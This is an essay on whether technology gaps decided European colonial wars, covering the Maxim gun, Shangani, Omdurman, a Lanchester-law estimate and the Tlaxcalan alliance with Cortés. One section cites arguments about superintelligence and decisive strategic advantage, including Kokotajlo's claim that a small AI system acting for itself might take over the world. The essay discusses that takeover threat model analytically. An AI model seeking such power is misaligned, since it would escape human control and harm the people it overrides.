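# Did technology gaps decide colonial wars, and could an AI gap between great powers do the same?

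## The two waves of conquest and the question they raise

Between the late fifteenth century and the First World War, European states and their settlers came to control most of the world's land, partly through very one-sided wars. From 1519 to 1572, small Spanish expeditions and their successors overthrew the Aztec and Inca empires. In the 1880s and 1890s, a handful of European states took most of Africa and large parts of Southeast Asia. Historians disagree about how much of this a technology gap explains. A technology gap is a difference in the weapons, transport and tools that two sides can bring to the fight, including what each can make, buy or repair. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have since used these wars as a guide to what a country with a large lead in AI could do to a rival.

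A much-quoted couplet records the belief that weapons settled the matter. It comes from Hilaire Belloc's *The Modern Traveller*, a comic poem of 1898:

> Whatever happens we have got
> The Maxim Gun, and they have not.

The Maxim was an early machine gun. In the poem, the lines are spoken by Captain Blood, a crooked company promoter who has gone to West Africa with two partners. They hire porters for wages and then change the wages to indenture. When the porters mutiny, Blood stands on a little mound and says the lines "beneath his breath". "They" are the expedition's own cheated workers, though people usually quote the lines as the boast of an imperial army. The narrator is the surviving partner, Mr. Rooter, whom *An Invitation to The Modern Traveller* reads as a boastful liar. Belloc could mock the belief only because readers already knew it, so the couplet is fair evidence that the idea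 was current in Britain in 1898, but not that it was correct.

### The two waves

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men. His main opponent was the Aztec Empire, a network of tribute-paying cities led by Tenochtitlan, the island city of the Mexica, and two partner cities. Tenochtitlan fell in 1521. Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca Empire, in the Andes, in 1532. According to the economic historian Philip Hoffman's *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?* (2015), Pizarro's 167 men surprised and crushed an imperial bodyguard of 5,000 to 6,000 and captured the emperor Atahualpa.

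The second wave had more invaders and moved faster. According to the historian Richard Evans in the lecture *Empire* (2011), a burst of German claims in 1884 triggered it, setting off something like a panic as other governments rushed to annex land before a competitor could. Delegates met in Berlin from November 1884 to February 1885 to set rules for annexation, and the meeting encouraged more of it.

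| Date | Place | Invader | Opponent | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1519–1521 | Central Mexico | Spanish expedition with local allies | Aztec Empire | Fall of Tenochtitlan |
| 1532–1572 | Andes | Spanish expeditions, later with local allies | Inca Empire | Spanish rule after four decades of intermittent war |
| 1881 | Tunisia | France | The Bey (the local ruler), then Muslim rebels | Occupation, with the Bey as nominal ruler |
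| 1882 | Egypt | Britain | Egyptian troops under Colonel Urabi | British victory at Tel el-Kebir, then occupation |
| 1884–1885 | South-West Africa, Togo, Cameroon, East Africa, New Guinea | Germany | Little fighting at first | Protectorates, mostly on paper |
| 1885 | Upper Burma | Britain | Kingdom of Burma | Occupation |
| 1885–1886 | Indochina | France | Armed bands and early nationalist rebels | A single French possession |
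| 1898 | Sudan | Britain and Egypt | The Mahdist state | Victory at Omdurman, then joint rule |

More than three hundred years separate the end of Inca resistance from the French occupation of Tunisia, and the weapons had little in common. Hoffman thinks Pizarro's greatest advantage lay in swords and lances wielded by horsemen, along with discipline and experience. Guns were few and slow to load. By the 1880s European troops carried breech-loading rifles, which load from the rear, and would soon get magazine rifles, which hold several cartridges. Both fire much faster than a muzzle-loader. Most of that change was recent. *Imperialism and War Technology*, a summary of a 1979 article by the historian Daniel Headrick, notes that until the 1830s the British Army used a musket much like the one its soldiers had carried at Blenheim in 1704.

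Crediting weapons with both waves therefore means making two separate claims, one about steel and horses and another about rapid fire, and either could be true without the other. *The World and the West*, a Cambridge history of European empire, criticizes the conventional account for grouping dissimilar experiences under the word "colonialism". Dividing the conquests into two waves is also a simplification, because Europeans kept conquering in between. The Portuguese seized ports around the Indian Ocean in the early sixteenth century, and the British took much of India before anyone had a practical breech-loader.

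The result is usually summed up by saying that Europeans controlled 84 percent of the world's land by 1914. Hoffman traced this figure to an earlier historian who gave no source, redid the calculation and got between 83.0 and 84.4 percent. But the figure includes Europe itself (about 8 percent), the whole Russian Empire, and former colonies such as the United States that had governed themselves for generations. The political scientist Paul MacDonald gives a much smaller figure in *Networks of Domination*, 40 percent of the world's territory by the First World War, according to a set of reviews of the book (McAllister, Lawrence and colleagues, 2015, *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 6*).

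Estimates for 1800 vary more. Hoffman uses 35 percent, though his recalculation ran from 36 to 51 percent, depending on how much of their claimed land in the Americas and Russian Asia Europeans really held. Evans gives 55 percent for 1800, 67 percent for 1878 and just over 84 percent for 1914. On Evans's numbers, Europeans added about 6.5 million square miles in the 78 years before 1878 and more than 8.6 million in the 36 years after it, nearly three times as much per year. MacDonald likewise places nearly half of all such conquests since 1815 in the 1880s and 1890s. This acceleration needs explaining. But Evans's numbers also imply that about four-fifths of the territory that was European in 1914, in this generous sense, was already European in 1878, six years before Hiram Maxim built a machine gun.

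### Battles, wars and lasting control

A colored map of 1890 also exaggerates what Europeans had won by then. Evans describes the partition of Africa at the end of the 1880s as very largely on paper. Otto von Bismarck, the German chancellor, annexed territories without sending troops, and large Islamic states still ruled the West African interior that Britain and France had divided by treaty. Whether technology decided "the conquest of Africa" depends on which event is meant, and people arguing about it often shift between three events.

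An army wins a battle when it destroys or drives off the force it faces. It wins a war when the opponent's organized resistance ends or the opposing government accepts terms. Lasting control means governing the place for years afterward, which involves collecting taxes, enforcing orders and putting down revolts. In Peru, forty years passed between the Spaniards' first victory and secure rule. Pizarro won the fight of 1532 in one surprise attack and executed Atahualpa the next year. In 1536 the Incas rebelled, and an army of over 100,000 besieged 190 Spaniards and their local allies in Cuzco for a year. The Spaniards held out, then fought one another, and did not finish off the last independent Inca state until 1572.

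The distinction also resolves some apparent disagreements. MacDonald uses the American occupation of Iraq after 2003 to show that superior arms do not bring political success, and blames the failure on the lack of earlier ties between Americans and Iraqi elites. Peter Liberman, a reviewer in the roundtable, answers that the easy victory over Iraq's army in 2003 supports the view MacDonald is attacking. They can both be right, because Liberman is talking about the initial war between the two armies and MacDonald about control of the country afterward.

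### What it means for a factor to decide

A factor decides an outcome if the outcome would probably have been different without it. We can only test this by imagining the war without the factor, and the answer depends on what we imagine in its place. A British column of 1898 would still have had magazine rifles and artillery without its Maxim guns, but it would have carried muskets if nothing invented after 1800 had been available. A historian could therefore consistently hold that the Maxim gun did not decide a given battle but the technology gap as a whole did.

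Several factors can decide the same outcome. Hoffman argues that Cortés's allies could not have taken Tenochtitlan by themselves, and that they joined him because Spanish weapons could open a breach in the Mexica lines for the allies' much larger forces to exploit. If he is right, the city would probably have held out if either the weapons or the allies had been missing, so both were decisive, and it makes no sense to assign each a percentage of the victory. But if either of two advantages would have been enough alone, removing just one changes nothing, so neither passes the test.

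*Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020), by the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, presents a different thought experiment. Suppose Cortés had found 500 local warriors, given them all the expedition's equipment, trained them to use it expertly and left. Kokotajlo doubts they would have conquered Mexico, and infers that the Spaniards must have had some further advantage, probably in strategy and diplomacy. This tests whether the equipment was sufficient. Even if it wasn't, it could still have been necessary, which is the sense of "decide" that matters for comparing explanations.

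The answer also depends on how "technology" is defined. Hoffman includes training, discipline, supply and administration, because he sees guns without them as like computers without software. That is reasonable for explaining why Europeans in particular got ahead. But it also makes the case for technology easier to argue, because the definition includes much of what other historians would credit to governments.

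Four explanations compete:

- Weapons: the military superiority thesis is the view that Europeans conquered because their forces were better armed and better organized than those they met.
- Local allies: on this view the invaders won because people of the invaded region fought for, supplied, guided or informed them, whatever their reasons, while the remaining opponents failed to unite.
- Disease: epidemics, smallpox above all, killed and disorganized peoples who had no previous exposure to them, although in tropical Africa disease mostly killed the Europeans.
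- State capacity: European governments could raise money, soldiers and supplies and deliver them where they were needed, and could do so again after a defeat.

These do not all answer the same question. MacDonald objects that the military superiority thesis predicts European success everywhere, so it cannot explain why some conquests were easy and others ended in ruin. That is a good objection to using the thesis to explain differences among colonial wars, but it has less force when the aim is to explain why Europeans were invading Africa rather than the reverse.

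### Why writers on AI cite these wars

Much of the current interest comes from the idea of superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, including weapons research. The first country to have it, the argument goes, could fit decades of military invention into a few years and open a technology gap as large as those in the colonial wars. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how a version of this argument became popular in US policy circles. In that version, AI as capable as people was imminent, it would arrive suddenly, and whoever got there first would seize lasting dominance. Such dominance is usually called "decisive strategic advantage", a term that a commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, traces to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). The military part of that idea is a decisive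 military advantage, which means superiority so great that its holder could defeat a rival with losses it would accept, whatever the rival did.

The Spanish conquests appeal to these writers because the Spaniards' lead was modest by modern standards and the result was enormous. Kokotajlo used them in 2020 to argue that a small AI system acting for itself, with skills and technology somewhat better than its opponents', might take over the world. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) applies the comparison to states, likening a sole possessor of superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs. Leopold Aschenbrenner also expects such a gap, but in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), he compares it to the Gulf War of 1991, in which a coalition with a lead of 20 to 30 years in military technology destroyed the Iraqi army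 in a ground war of 100 hours.

Iraq in 1991 was far weaker than the United States, and the Incas had never seen a horse. But these writers worry most about the rivalry between the United States and China, which are peer states, close enough in wealth, industry and arms that neither could normally expect to conquer the other. A peer can often copy or buy a new weapon before the gap becomes fatal. It can also see the danger coming, which the Inca emperor Atahualpa could not. Both countries also have nuclear weapons, so even a state that was losing badly might be able to destroy the winner's cities. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) therefore compares the AI race with the nuclear arms race of the late 1950s and early 1960s, when threats of all-out war were hard to believe because they carried such a high risk of catastrophe.

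The European empires treated one another quite differently from the people they conquered. Bismarck told an explorer in 1888 that "my map of Africa lies in Europe", with Russia on one side and France on the other. Britain and Germany settled their claims in East Africa by exchanging Zanzibar for the North Sea island of Heligoland. In 1898, British and French forces met at Fashoda on the Upper Nile, and the French, who were weaker there, withdrew without a battle. When the same powers went to war in 1914, both sides had machine guns, which had helped small forces overrun large territories in Africa but now helped hold the Western Front in place for years. Anyone who wants to apply the colonial precedent to the United States and China has to explain how one would gain an advantage over the other like Spain's over the Incas, and how it would keep that advantage long enough to use it.

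## The view that weapons decided the wars of the late nineteenth century

Historians of late nineteenth-century imperialism mostly asked why European governments wanted colonies, while Daniel Headrick asked how they took them. In a 1979 article and in the books *The Tools of Empire* (1981) and *Power over Peoples* (2010), Headrick argued that conquest needs means as well as motives, and that the means improved enormously during the nineteenth century. In *Imperialism and Technology*, the introduction to the later book, Headrick (2010) identifies three breakthroughs: the steamboat, medicine (chiefly quinine against malaria) and new firearms. The firearms made expansion "cheap, easy, and rapid".

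The case rests on comparing European campaigns before and after the arrival of steam and fast-firing rifles. Headrick argues that by the early nineteenth century Europeans had gone about as far as their existing weapons, tactics and organization would take them. The British had been defeated in Afghanistan, the French were suffering very heavy losses in Algeria, and attempts to enter tropical Africa kept failing. With the new technology, the same states succeeded where they had failed before. Headrick does not extend this to every conquest, and attributes earlier British success in India to tactics and organization rather than weapons. Even for the late nineteenth century, *Imperialism and Technology* treats technology as necessary but not sufficient, which is still enough for it to have decided the outcome.

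Headrick also regards a technological advantage as a motive in its own right, because a government that can coerce others cheaply will be tempted to try. On this version of the argument, better rifles won battles and also led governments to start wars they would once have thought too expensive.

### From the flintlock to the magazine rifle

The starting point was the smoothbore flintlock musket. A soldier rammed powder and a lead ball down the muzzle, and a spark from a flint set off the charge. According to the South African Military History Society, well-trained troops could fire about four rounds a minute, and only for short periods. Rain could stop the gun from firing, and a shooter had little chance of hitting one man much beyond 100 yards.

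The percussion cap, a small metal cup of explosive that goes off when a hammer strikes it, let guns fire reliably in wet weather. Rifling, spiral grooves inside the barrel, made the bullet spin and fly straight. Once soldiers had a pointed bullet that was easy to load, rifling raised the useful range to several hundred yards. *Imperialism and War Technology* describes these changes as the perfecting of the muzzle-loader. They did little to increase the rate of fire, because soldiers still loaded the gun from the front.

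Breech-loading rifles let soldiers fire faster. The British converted their Enfield rifles by cutting two and a half inches from the rear of the barrel and fitting a steel block designed by Jacob Snider of New York. According to Osprey Publishing, this raised the rate of fire from three or four rounds a minute to eight or nine. Soldiers could also now reload lying down. The Martini-Henry, which the British Army began to evaluate in 1868, fired faster still, and McNab reports 20 accurate shots in 53 seconds during trials. Its sights went up to 1,450 yards, according to the South African Military History Society, though at that distance troops fired volleys at a crowd without expecting to hit any particular man.

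In 1888 the British adopted a magazine rifle, the Lee-Metford. Cartwright's *Battle of Omdurman* gives its rate of fire in battle as 12 rounds a minute. The Martini-Henry fired faster in its trials, but those lasted only a minute, and soldiers in battle had to make their ammunition last all day. Cordite, a nearly smokeless powder, may have mattered as much as the magazine. Black powder surrounded a firing line with white smoke, which gave away its position and hid the enemy after the first few volleys.

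British troops on the North-West Frontier of India found in 1895 that the new rifle's bullet often failed to stop a charging man, according to British Battles' *Battle of Omdurman*. The British responded with the dum-dum bullet, which tore a much larger wound. Europeans used it on Africans and Asians but not on one another, according to *Imperialism and War Technology*.

By the 1890s, a European rifleman could fire about three times as fast as a musketeer and several times as far. The people he fought often had guns too, but old ones, and some of their muskets may have been used at Waterloo. Weapons and Warfare notes that the explorer John Hanning Speke found flintlocks around Lake Victoria in 1862, and that the Bangala fired muskets at Henry Morton Stanley on the Congo in 1876.

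### How the Maxim gun worked

Earlier machine guns, such as the Gatling and the Gardner, fired only as long as someone turned a crank. Hiram Maxim, an American inventor living in Britain, saw that recoil, the backward kick of each shot, could work the gun's mechanism instead. Modern Firearms' *Gun automatics* dates the first patent for a recoil-operated gun to 1883.

The main difficulty was timing. When a cartridge goes off, its metal case seals the rear of the barrel against very high gas pressure. Maxim, in *US321513A*, the American patent filed in May 1884, explains that the case will burst if the mechanism pulls it out before the pressure drops. Maxim's solution was to let the barrel itself slide, and to keep it locked to the breechblock (the plug that closes its rear end) for the first part of the recoil. The gun then worked in five steps:

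1. The gunner presses the trigger and the cartridge fires. Recoil drives the barrel and breechblock backward together.
2. After a short distance, when the pressure has fallen, the lock opens. The barrel stops, but the breechblock keeps moving.
3. The moving block pulls out the empty case, takes a fresh cartridge from the belt and cocks the firing mechanism. It also stores some of its energy for the return trip.
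4. That energy drives the block forward again. The block pushes the fresh cartridge into the barrel and locks itself in place.
5. If the gunner is still pressing the trigger, the gun fires and the cycle starts again.

Maxim's 1884 design stored the energy with a crank and a weighted lever that acted as a flywheel. According to Weapons and Warfare, he soon replaced the crank with a toggle, a pair of hinged levers that is rigid when straight and folds when bent. A spring returned the parts to position. The improved gun weighed just over 40 pounds and took its cartridges from a cloth belt with a pocket for each. Forgotten Weapons' *Maxim Prototype* gives a top rate of 500 to 600 rounds a minute, about what 40 to 50 men with Lee-Metfords could fire. The drawback was the gun's complexity, and *The Ordnance and Machine Guns of the British South Africa Company* (Cross, 2013) notes that crews usually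 carried a spare lock because they could rarely repair a broken one in the field.

The British Army had made the Maxim its standard machine gun by the early 1890s, according to NavWeaps' *Russian 7.62mm Maxim MG*. The gun was first used on a large scale in battle at Shangani in October 1893, about ten years after the first patent. It therefore played no part in the rush of protectorates in 1884 and 1885, when Hiram Maxim was still demonstrating prototypes, so if weapons explain the start of the scramble, those weapons were rifles.

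### Shangani, 1893

In October 1893 the British South Africa Company, a chartered company run by Cecil Rhodes, invaded the Ndebele kingdom in what is now western Zimbabwe. Zimbabwe Field Guide's *The Battle of Shangani* reprints the reports of two of its officers, Major Patrick Forbes and Sir John Willoughby. The invading columns had 672 white men and about 1,055 Shona, mostly allies but also some captives freed from the Ndebele. (The guide also prints 1,015, but only the higher number fits its total of 1,727.) On the night of 24 October they formed their wagons into a laager, or fort, near the Shangani River. They had five Maxims, a hand-cranked Gardner, a lever-worked Nordenfelt and three light artillery pieces.

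A prisoner later said that at least 5,000 Ndebele had surrounded the camp. Major I. M. Tomes, who reconstructed the battle, thinks about 3,800 fought. Many had rifles, including Martini-Henrys, the same model the Company's men carried. Rhodes had supplied the Martini-Henrys in exchange for a mining concession.

The Ndebele planned to creep up in the dark and rush the wagons with stabbing spears, but just before four in the morning they ran into some Shona who were fetching water, and the alarm went up. They overran the Shona camp outside the laager. Most of them then stayed in the bush 300 to 500 yards from the wagons and fired, generally too high. Forbes attributed the high shooting to a belief that raising the sights made a rifle shoot harder. According to a review in Connections, Headrick found that warriors in many colonial wars likewise gave up effective spears and bows for guns they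 used less well, because guns let them avoid fighting at close range.

Popular accounts exaggerate how one-sided the result was. Military Trader's *Game Changer* reports that around 1,500 Ndebele died and the Company lost four men. Willoughby, who counted bodies on the field, called 200 to 300 Ndebele dead a low estimate and thought 500 to 600 killed and wounded was fair. He listed 23 killed and 38 wounded on the Company's side, and all but seven of these 61 people were African. By his figures, the Ndebele suffered 8 to 10 casualties for each one on the Company's side. Other witnesses put the African dead on the Company's side at 40 or more, including women and children, and admitted that the Company's own machine guns had killed some of them in the confusion. If they were right, the ratio was lower.

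The ammunition returns are also evidence against the popular version. Forbes recorded 3,645 rounds for the rifles, Maxims and Nordenfelt together, and another 400 for the Gardner. If the defenders had killed 1,500 people with these rounds, they would have used fewer than three per death, in a fight that began before dawn. Even Willoughby's estimate works out at about seven bullets per casualty, a suspiciously high hit rate, though shells accounted for some of the losses. Five Maxims firing without a pause would have used up the 3,645 rounds in about a minute and a half, so they must have fired in short bursts.

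Captain Charles Lendy, who commanded the Company's guns, still gave the Maxims most of the credit. In a letter printed in the Manawatu Herald's *The Maxim Gun in Action*, he reported that the Ndebele did not mind rifle fire, since they had Martinis too, and wrote that "They would fight us if we left our Maxims at home". He was writing to Hiram Maxim, who sold the guns, so the letter is hardly neutral. But it is consistent with Willoughby's account that fire from seven machine guns broke the first attack after 20 minutes.

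The second battle of the war makes it less likely that the Maxim in particular was necessary. About 6,000 Ndebele, some 1,000 of them with Martini-Henrys, attacked the columns at Bembesi on 1 November, according to Zimbabwe Field Guide's *Battle of Bembesi*. They lost again, and Cross finds that the old hand-cranked Gardner caused more casualties there than the Maxims did. Rapid fire from behind wagons probably decided both battles, but a gun from the previous generation could provide it.

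### Omdurman, 1898

Omdurman was a much larger battle. The Mahdists had driven the Egyptian government out of Sudan in the 1880s and set up an Islamic state, which the Khalifa Abdullah ruled by 1898. General Herbert Kitchener advanced up the Nile against them with a British, Egyptian and Sudanese army supplied by a new railway. On 2 September 1898, about 50,000 Mahdists attacked the army's camp across an open plain. Thousands had muskets or older breech-loading rifles, but most carried swords and spears.

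| Account | Kitchener's losses | Mahdist losses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Carlson | 48 killed, 382 wounded | 11,000 killed, 16,000 wounded |
| Cartwright | 291 killed and wounded | At least 11,000 killed, 6,000 wounded, 5,000 captured |
| Military Trader | 48 killed, 382 wounded | 12,000 killed, 13,000 wounded |

The first row comes from Carlson's *From Spion Kop to the Somme* (2008), which took it from the *Oxford Companion to Military History*. The accounts nearly agree on the number of Mahdist dead but differ widely on the wounded, as one would expect, since Kitchener left the enemy's wounded on the field and nobody had a hospital list to count from. For Kitchener's own side, the figure of 430 has the advantage of being broken down into killed and wounded, unlike the figure of 291.

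At Omdurman, the artillery opened fire at about 2,750 meters and caused heavy casualties before the Mahdists came within range of any other weapon, according to the encyclopedia entry *Battle of Omdurman*. Gunboats on the Nile also shelled them. The infantry then began firing volleys at about 2,000 yards. Cartwright quotes the journalist G. W. Steevens, who watched soldiers swap rifles that had grown too hot to hold and saw charging lines stopped abruptly by a shrapnel shell or a Maxim gun. None of the attackers got within 300 meters of the British line, according to Carlson.

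None of these accounts breaks down the deaths by weapon, and it may be impossible to do so. Winston Churchill, then a cavalry officer, walked over the field afterward and tried to match the heaps of bodies to the units that had faced them. At one such place, according to the passage reproduced by the International Churchill Society (2014), an infantry brigade, three artillery batteries and eight Maxims had all fired at the same men as they repulsed the Khalifa's attack.

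The Maxims seem to have been the least necessary of the three. If one Maxim fired as many bullets as 40 to 50 riflemen, even 40 Maxims added at most the fire of 2,000 rifles to an army of about 25,000 men. This comparison leaves out their ability to concentrate fire on a rush at the critical moment, which Steevens saw. But without them the Mahdists would still have had to cross well over a mile of open ground under shells and volleys. The Khalifa escaped with about 10,000 followers, and the war went on until November 1899.

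### Measuring the gap with Lanchester's square law

Frederick Lanchester, a British engineer, published a simple mathematical model of combat in 1914. It describes a fight in which both sides shoot at each other and every survivor can hit any enemy. Let A be the number of Anglo-Egyptian soldiers still fighting at time t, and M the number of Mahdists. Let a be the number of Mahdists that one Anglo-Egyptian soldier puts out of action per minute, and m the number of Anglo-Egyptians that one Mahdist puts out of action per minute. Each side then loses men in proportion to the number of enemies shooting at it:

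dA/dt = −mM

dM/dt = −aA

Dividing the first equation by the second removes time and gives aA dA = mM dM. Let A₀ and M₀ be the numbers at the start, and A₁ and M₁ the numbers still unhurt at the end. Integrating over the battle then gives:

a(A₀² − A₁²) = m(M₀² − M₁²)

Under the square law, doubling the number of soldiers strengthens an army as much as making each soldier four times as effective, because a larger force does more damage and also spreads the enemy's fire over more people.

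For Omdurman, take 25,800 Anglo-Egyptians with 430 casualties and 52,000 Mahdists with 25,000. The numbers still unhurt at the end are 25,370 and 27,000. The relative effectiveness of one soldier on each side is then:

a/m = (52,000² − 27,000²) / (25,800² − 25,370²) ≈ 1,975 million / 22 million ≈ 90

By this measure, each Anglo-Egyptian soldier was about 90 times as effective as each Mahdist. Because the Mahdists had twice as many men, Kitchener's soldiers needed to be about four times as effective to win. Their advantage was more than 20 times what they needed, which suggests that the army could have given up much of its equipment and still won.

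The number varies with the inputs, but not enough to change that conclusion. Using 27,000 Mahdist casualties raises it to about 94. Using only 17,000, as Cartwright's figures for killed and wounded imply, lowers it to about 67. If we also use Cartwright's lower figure for Kitchener's losses and his rounder army sizes, it rises to about 98. Counting only the dead gives more than 400, but that is misleading because Kitchener had hospital barges for his own wounded and left the enemy's wounded to die.

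A bigger problem is that the model exaggerates how effective each Anglo-Egyptian soldier was. It credits him with the work of the howitzers and gunboats. It assumes that all 52,000 Mahdists were in the fight from the start, although they attacked in separate bodies at different times. It also assumes that everyone could shoot. A man with a spear does no damage at 300 meters, however brave or skilled he is, but he would have been dangerous at arm's length in the dark. Under Lanchester's second law, which covers hand-to-hand fighting, numbers give no such bonus and relative effectiveness is just the loss ratio, which is 58 for Omdurman.

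The result is also too low for other reasons. Many of Kitchener's men were on the flanks or in reserve for much of the morning and had nobody to shoot at. The 21st Lancers, a British cavalry regiment, charged what turned out to be about 3,000 men hidden in a trench. The losses in that fight had little to do with firepower, and excluding them would raise the figure.

In April 1898, before Omdurman, Kitchener attacked a Mahdist army that was waiting behind a thorn fence and trenches at the Atbara River. Churchill's *The River War* describes nearly 11,000 infantry walking toward the fence under cover of their own fire. They began to lose men at 250 yards, then took about 400 casualties in the five minutes they needed to cross the fence and trenches. In all, 559 of Kitchener's men were killed or wounded, and the official estimate of Mahdist dead was 3,000. Cartwright puts Kitchener's dead at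 81. About 37 Mahdists were therefore killed for each of Kitchener's men killed at the Atbara, compared with about 229 at Omdurman.

Kitchener received howitzers, more Maxims and three new gunboats between the two battles, which accounts for some of the difference. But his infantry had much the same rifles in both. The larger change was that the Mahdists defended trenches in April and charged across a plain in September. *Imperialism and War Technology* identifies the habit of attacking as a major cause of such defeats, since the new weapons favored the defender. Kitchener won both battles, so the Mahdists' tactics affected his losses more than the outcome.

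### Steamers and the Opium Wars

The gunboats at Omdurman belonged to an older part of Headrick's case. A sailing warship could control a coast but needed wind and deep water, whereas a steamer could carry heavy guns up a river against the current. By the 1890s the British had improved these steamers considerably. The Nile gunboat *Zafir* was 140 feet long and drew only 39 inches of water, according to Weapons and Warfare. It could travel at 12 miles an hour and carried a 12-pounder, two 6-pounders and two Maxim machine guns.

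Headrick regards the steamboat as a major factor in the First Opium War (1839–1842), in which Britain forced China's Qing dynasty to open ports to its trade. British troops did not get breech-loaders until well after that war, so the steamboat is separate evidence that technology mattered. China also had large inland cities and moved trade along its rivers, so a small force that controlled the rivers could do disproportionate damage.

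Paul MacDonald argues that conquerors succeeded mainly through earlier ties with local elites. In the roundtable by McAllister and colleagues, the military historian Michael Neiberg objects that the Opium Wars don't fit this argument well. The British had few such ties in China, and Neiberg thinks they won both the first war and the second (1856–1860) largely through better technology and organization. He does not want to replace one single-cause explanation with another, and grants that the Qing dynasty's internal troubles also helped the British.

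MacDonald accepts that military power was important here, but argues that internal divisions and revolts, above all the Taiping Rebellion, limited the Qing dynasty's ability to resist, and that a new group of commercially minded officials at Canton and Shanghai gave the court reasons to compromise. The rebellion is a good explanation for the second war, but it cannot explain the first, which ended eight years before the rebellion broke out. MacDonald is more convincing about what followed. British ships and guns may well have decided both wars, but they did not give Britain control of China, where Europeans depended on Chinese middlemen and struggled to do business beyond the treaty ports.

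### The argument from timing

Evidence from single battles can't show that better weapons decided whole wars. Peter Liberman offers a broader argument for the military superiority thesis, which starts from the surge of conquests in the 1880s and 1890s in MacDonald's own count. He reasons that something must have changed around then, and suggests it was the modern rifle, which Western armies had and most of their opponents did not yet have. If local ties and divisions had been the main cause, they would have had to shift in the invaders' favor across much of Africa and Asia at about the same time, and Liberman finds it hard to imagine what could have caused that.

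McAllister and colleagues also include a point that Liberman takes from Headrick. In the same years, settlers and their governments in the United States, Argentina and Chile were extending their control over Indigenous peoples in their own hinterlands. None of these countries was taking part in the European scramble for Africa. New rifles could explain both the European rush to claim African land and Argentina's conquest of its southern plains at the same time, while rivalry between Britain, France and Germany can explain only the first.

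The timing does not fit this view perfectly, because British troops had fast breech-loaders from the late 1860s, more than a decade before the boom began. Perhaps armies needed time to equip themselves and governments needed time to notice how cheap conquest had become, but something else may also have triggered the boom. To the extent that the count includes the 1880s protectorates that existed only on paper, it reflects the pace of diplomacy as well as military success.

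Liberman's argument also depends on the rifles not spreading, which was partly a matter of policy. According to Weapons and Warfare, Europeans in the 1870s were already alarmed that more modern guns were reaching Africa. Colonial governments tried to keep these guns from Africans. Storey's *Guns, Race, and Power in Colonial South Africa* records that the Boer republics banned Africans from owning any guns. People got around such controls whenever they had a reason to sell, as Rhodes did when he wanted a mining concession from the Ndebele. The Ethiopian emperor Menelik II built up an unusually large stock of modern rifles and beat an Italian army at Adwa in 1896. MacDonald cites Adwa as evidence against the military superiority thesis, but Liberman counts it as support because the Italians lost to an opponent who had closed much of the technology gap.

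## The view that Indigenous allies conquered Mexico and Peru

Many historians now think Cortés and Pizarro could each overthrow an empire with so few Spaniards because Indigenous allies did most of the fighting. Rapid-fire rifles and steamboats cannot explain this first wave of conquest, because nobody in the sixteenth century had them.

Dyck (2024), in *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography*, places this view in the New Conquest History, a school that developed in the 1990s as scholars began to check the conquistadors' accounts against sources in Indigenous languages. Its best-known book is Matthew Restall's *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003). In *Native conquistadors*, the archaeologist David Carballo argues that the invasion of Mexico would have been impossible without Native groups who saw a chance to overturn the existing order. The conquistadors had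 a motive to leave these groups out of their accounts, since they wrote partly to win rewards from the Crown. According to *Behind-the-Scenes of the Spanish Conquest*, they deliberately understated the number of Native soldiers in their petitions.

### The war with Tlaxcala, 1519

Cortés landed near Veracruz on 22 April 1519. The governor of Cuba had ordered him only to explore and trade. Learn's *The Fall of the Aztec Empire* explains that Cortés scuttled his ships so that men loyal to the governor could not sail home. He had two interpreters. Gerónimo de Aguilar, a shipwrecked Spaniard, had learned Maya in captivity, and Malintzin, an enslaved woman whom the Maya had given to Cortés, spoke both Maya and Nahuatl, the language of the Aztecs. Through them he learned that the Totonacs of the coast resented the Aztec tax collectors, and that an inland state called Tlaxcala had been fighting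 the Aztecs for decades.

In late August Cortés marched inland with 300 Spaniards, 50 Totonac warriors, 200 porters and 17 horses, according to a 2007 account of the fighting with Tlaxcala in *Military History* magazine, republished by HistoryNet. The Tlaxcalans drew the Spaniards into an ambush, then attacked them again on each of the next two days. Cortés had 32 crossbows, four light cannon and 15 harquebuses, early guns fired with a burning cord. A harquebus took about a minute and a half to load and fire, and a crossbow took a minute. A Tlaxcalan could shoot or throw about six arrows, stones or darts in a minute, but Spanish armor stopped most of them at a distance, while Spanish shot and crossbow bolts went through the Tlaxcalans' quilted cotton armor. The Spaniards therefore survived by keeping their attackers at a distance.

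The Tlaxcalans responded by attacking at night, when the Spaniards could not see to aim. By the end of that fight, 50 of the 300 Spaniards were dead and most of the others were wounded. The article estimates that the porters had carried only enough ammunition for a total of 7 to 12 hours of hard fighting, and concludes that the Tlaxcalans could have finished Cortés off with a brief encirclement. The figures come from men who exaggerated both their deeds and their difficulties, but even their accounts describe an expedition close to collapse.

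Tlaxcala's council then called off the war. The state was a confederacy of four provinces, and one of its rulers, Xicotencatl the Elder, had urged the others to fight. His rival Maxixcatl had more to gain from peace and withdrew his troops. Tlaxcala was also losing its long war with the Aztecs, who had surrounded it and taken away its allies one by one. It had perhaps twenty years of independence left at most.

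The article also gives a tactical motive for the alliance. Armies in central Mexico used the same weapons and tried to keep an unbroken front, so the larger army usually won by outflanking the smaller one. The Tlaxcalans had just seen Spanish missiles break up their own ranks, and on this account they thought of the tactic Hoffman describes themselves, using Spaniards to open gaps in the enemy line for a larger allied army. This motive is harder to prove than the political one, because a state in Tlaxcala's position had good reason to want any ally that was hard to kill.

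### The flight from Tenochtitlan, June 1520

Carballo estimates in Learn's article that between 10,000 and 20,000 Tlaxcalan warriors joined Cortés. The combined army first went to Cholula and massacred thousands of its people. Cortés told the king that he had acted to prevent treachery. In a later book, which Cañizares-Esguerra reviews in *When Montezuma Met Cortés*, Restall argues instead that the Tlaxcalans planned the massacre to punish Cholula for leaving their alliance and joining the Aztecs.

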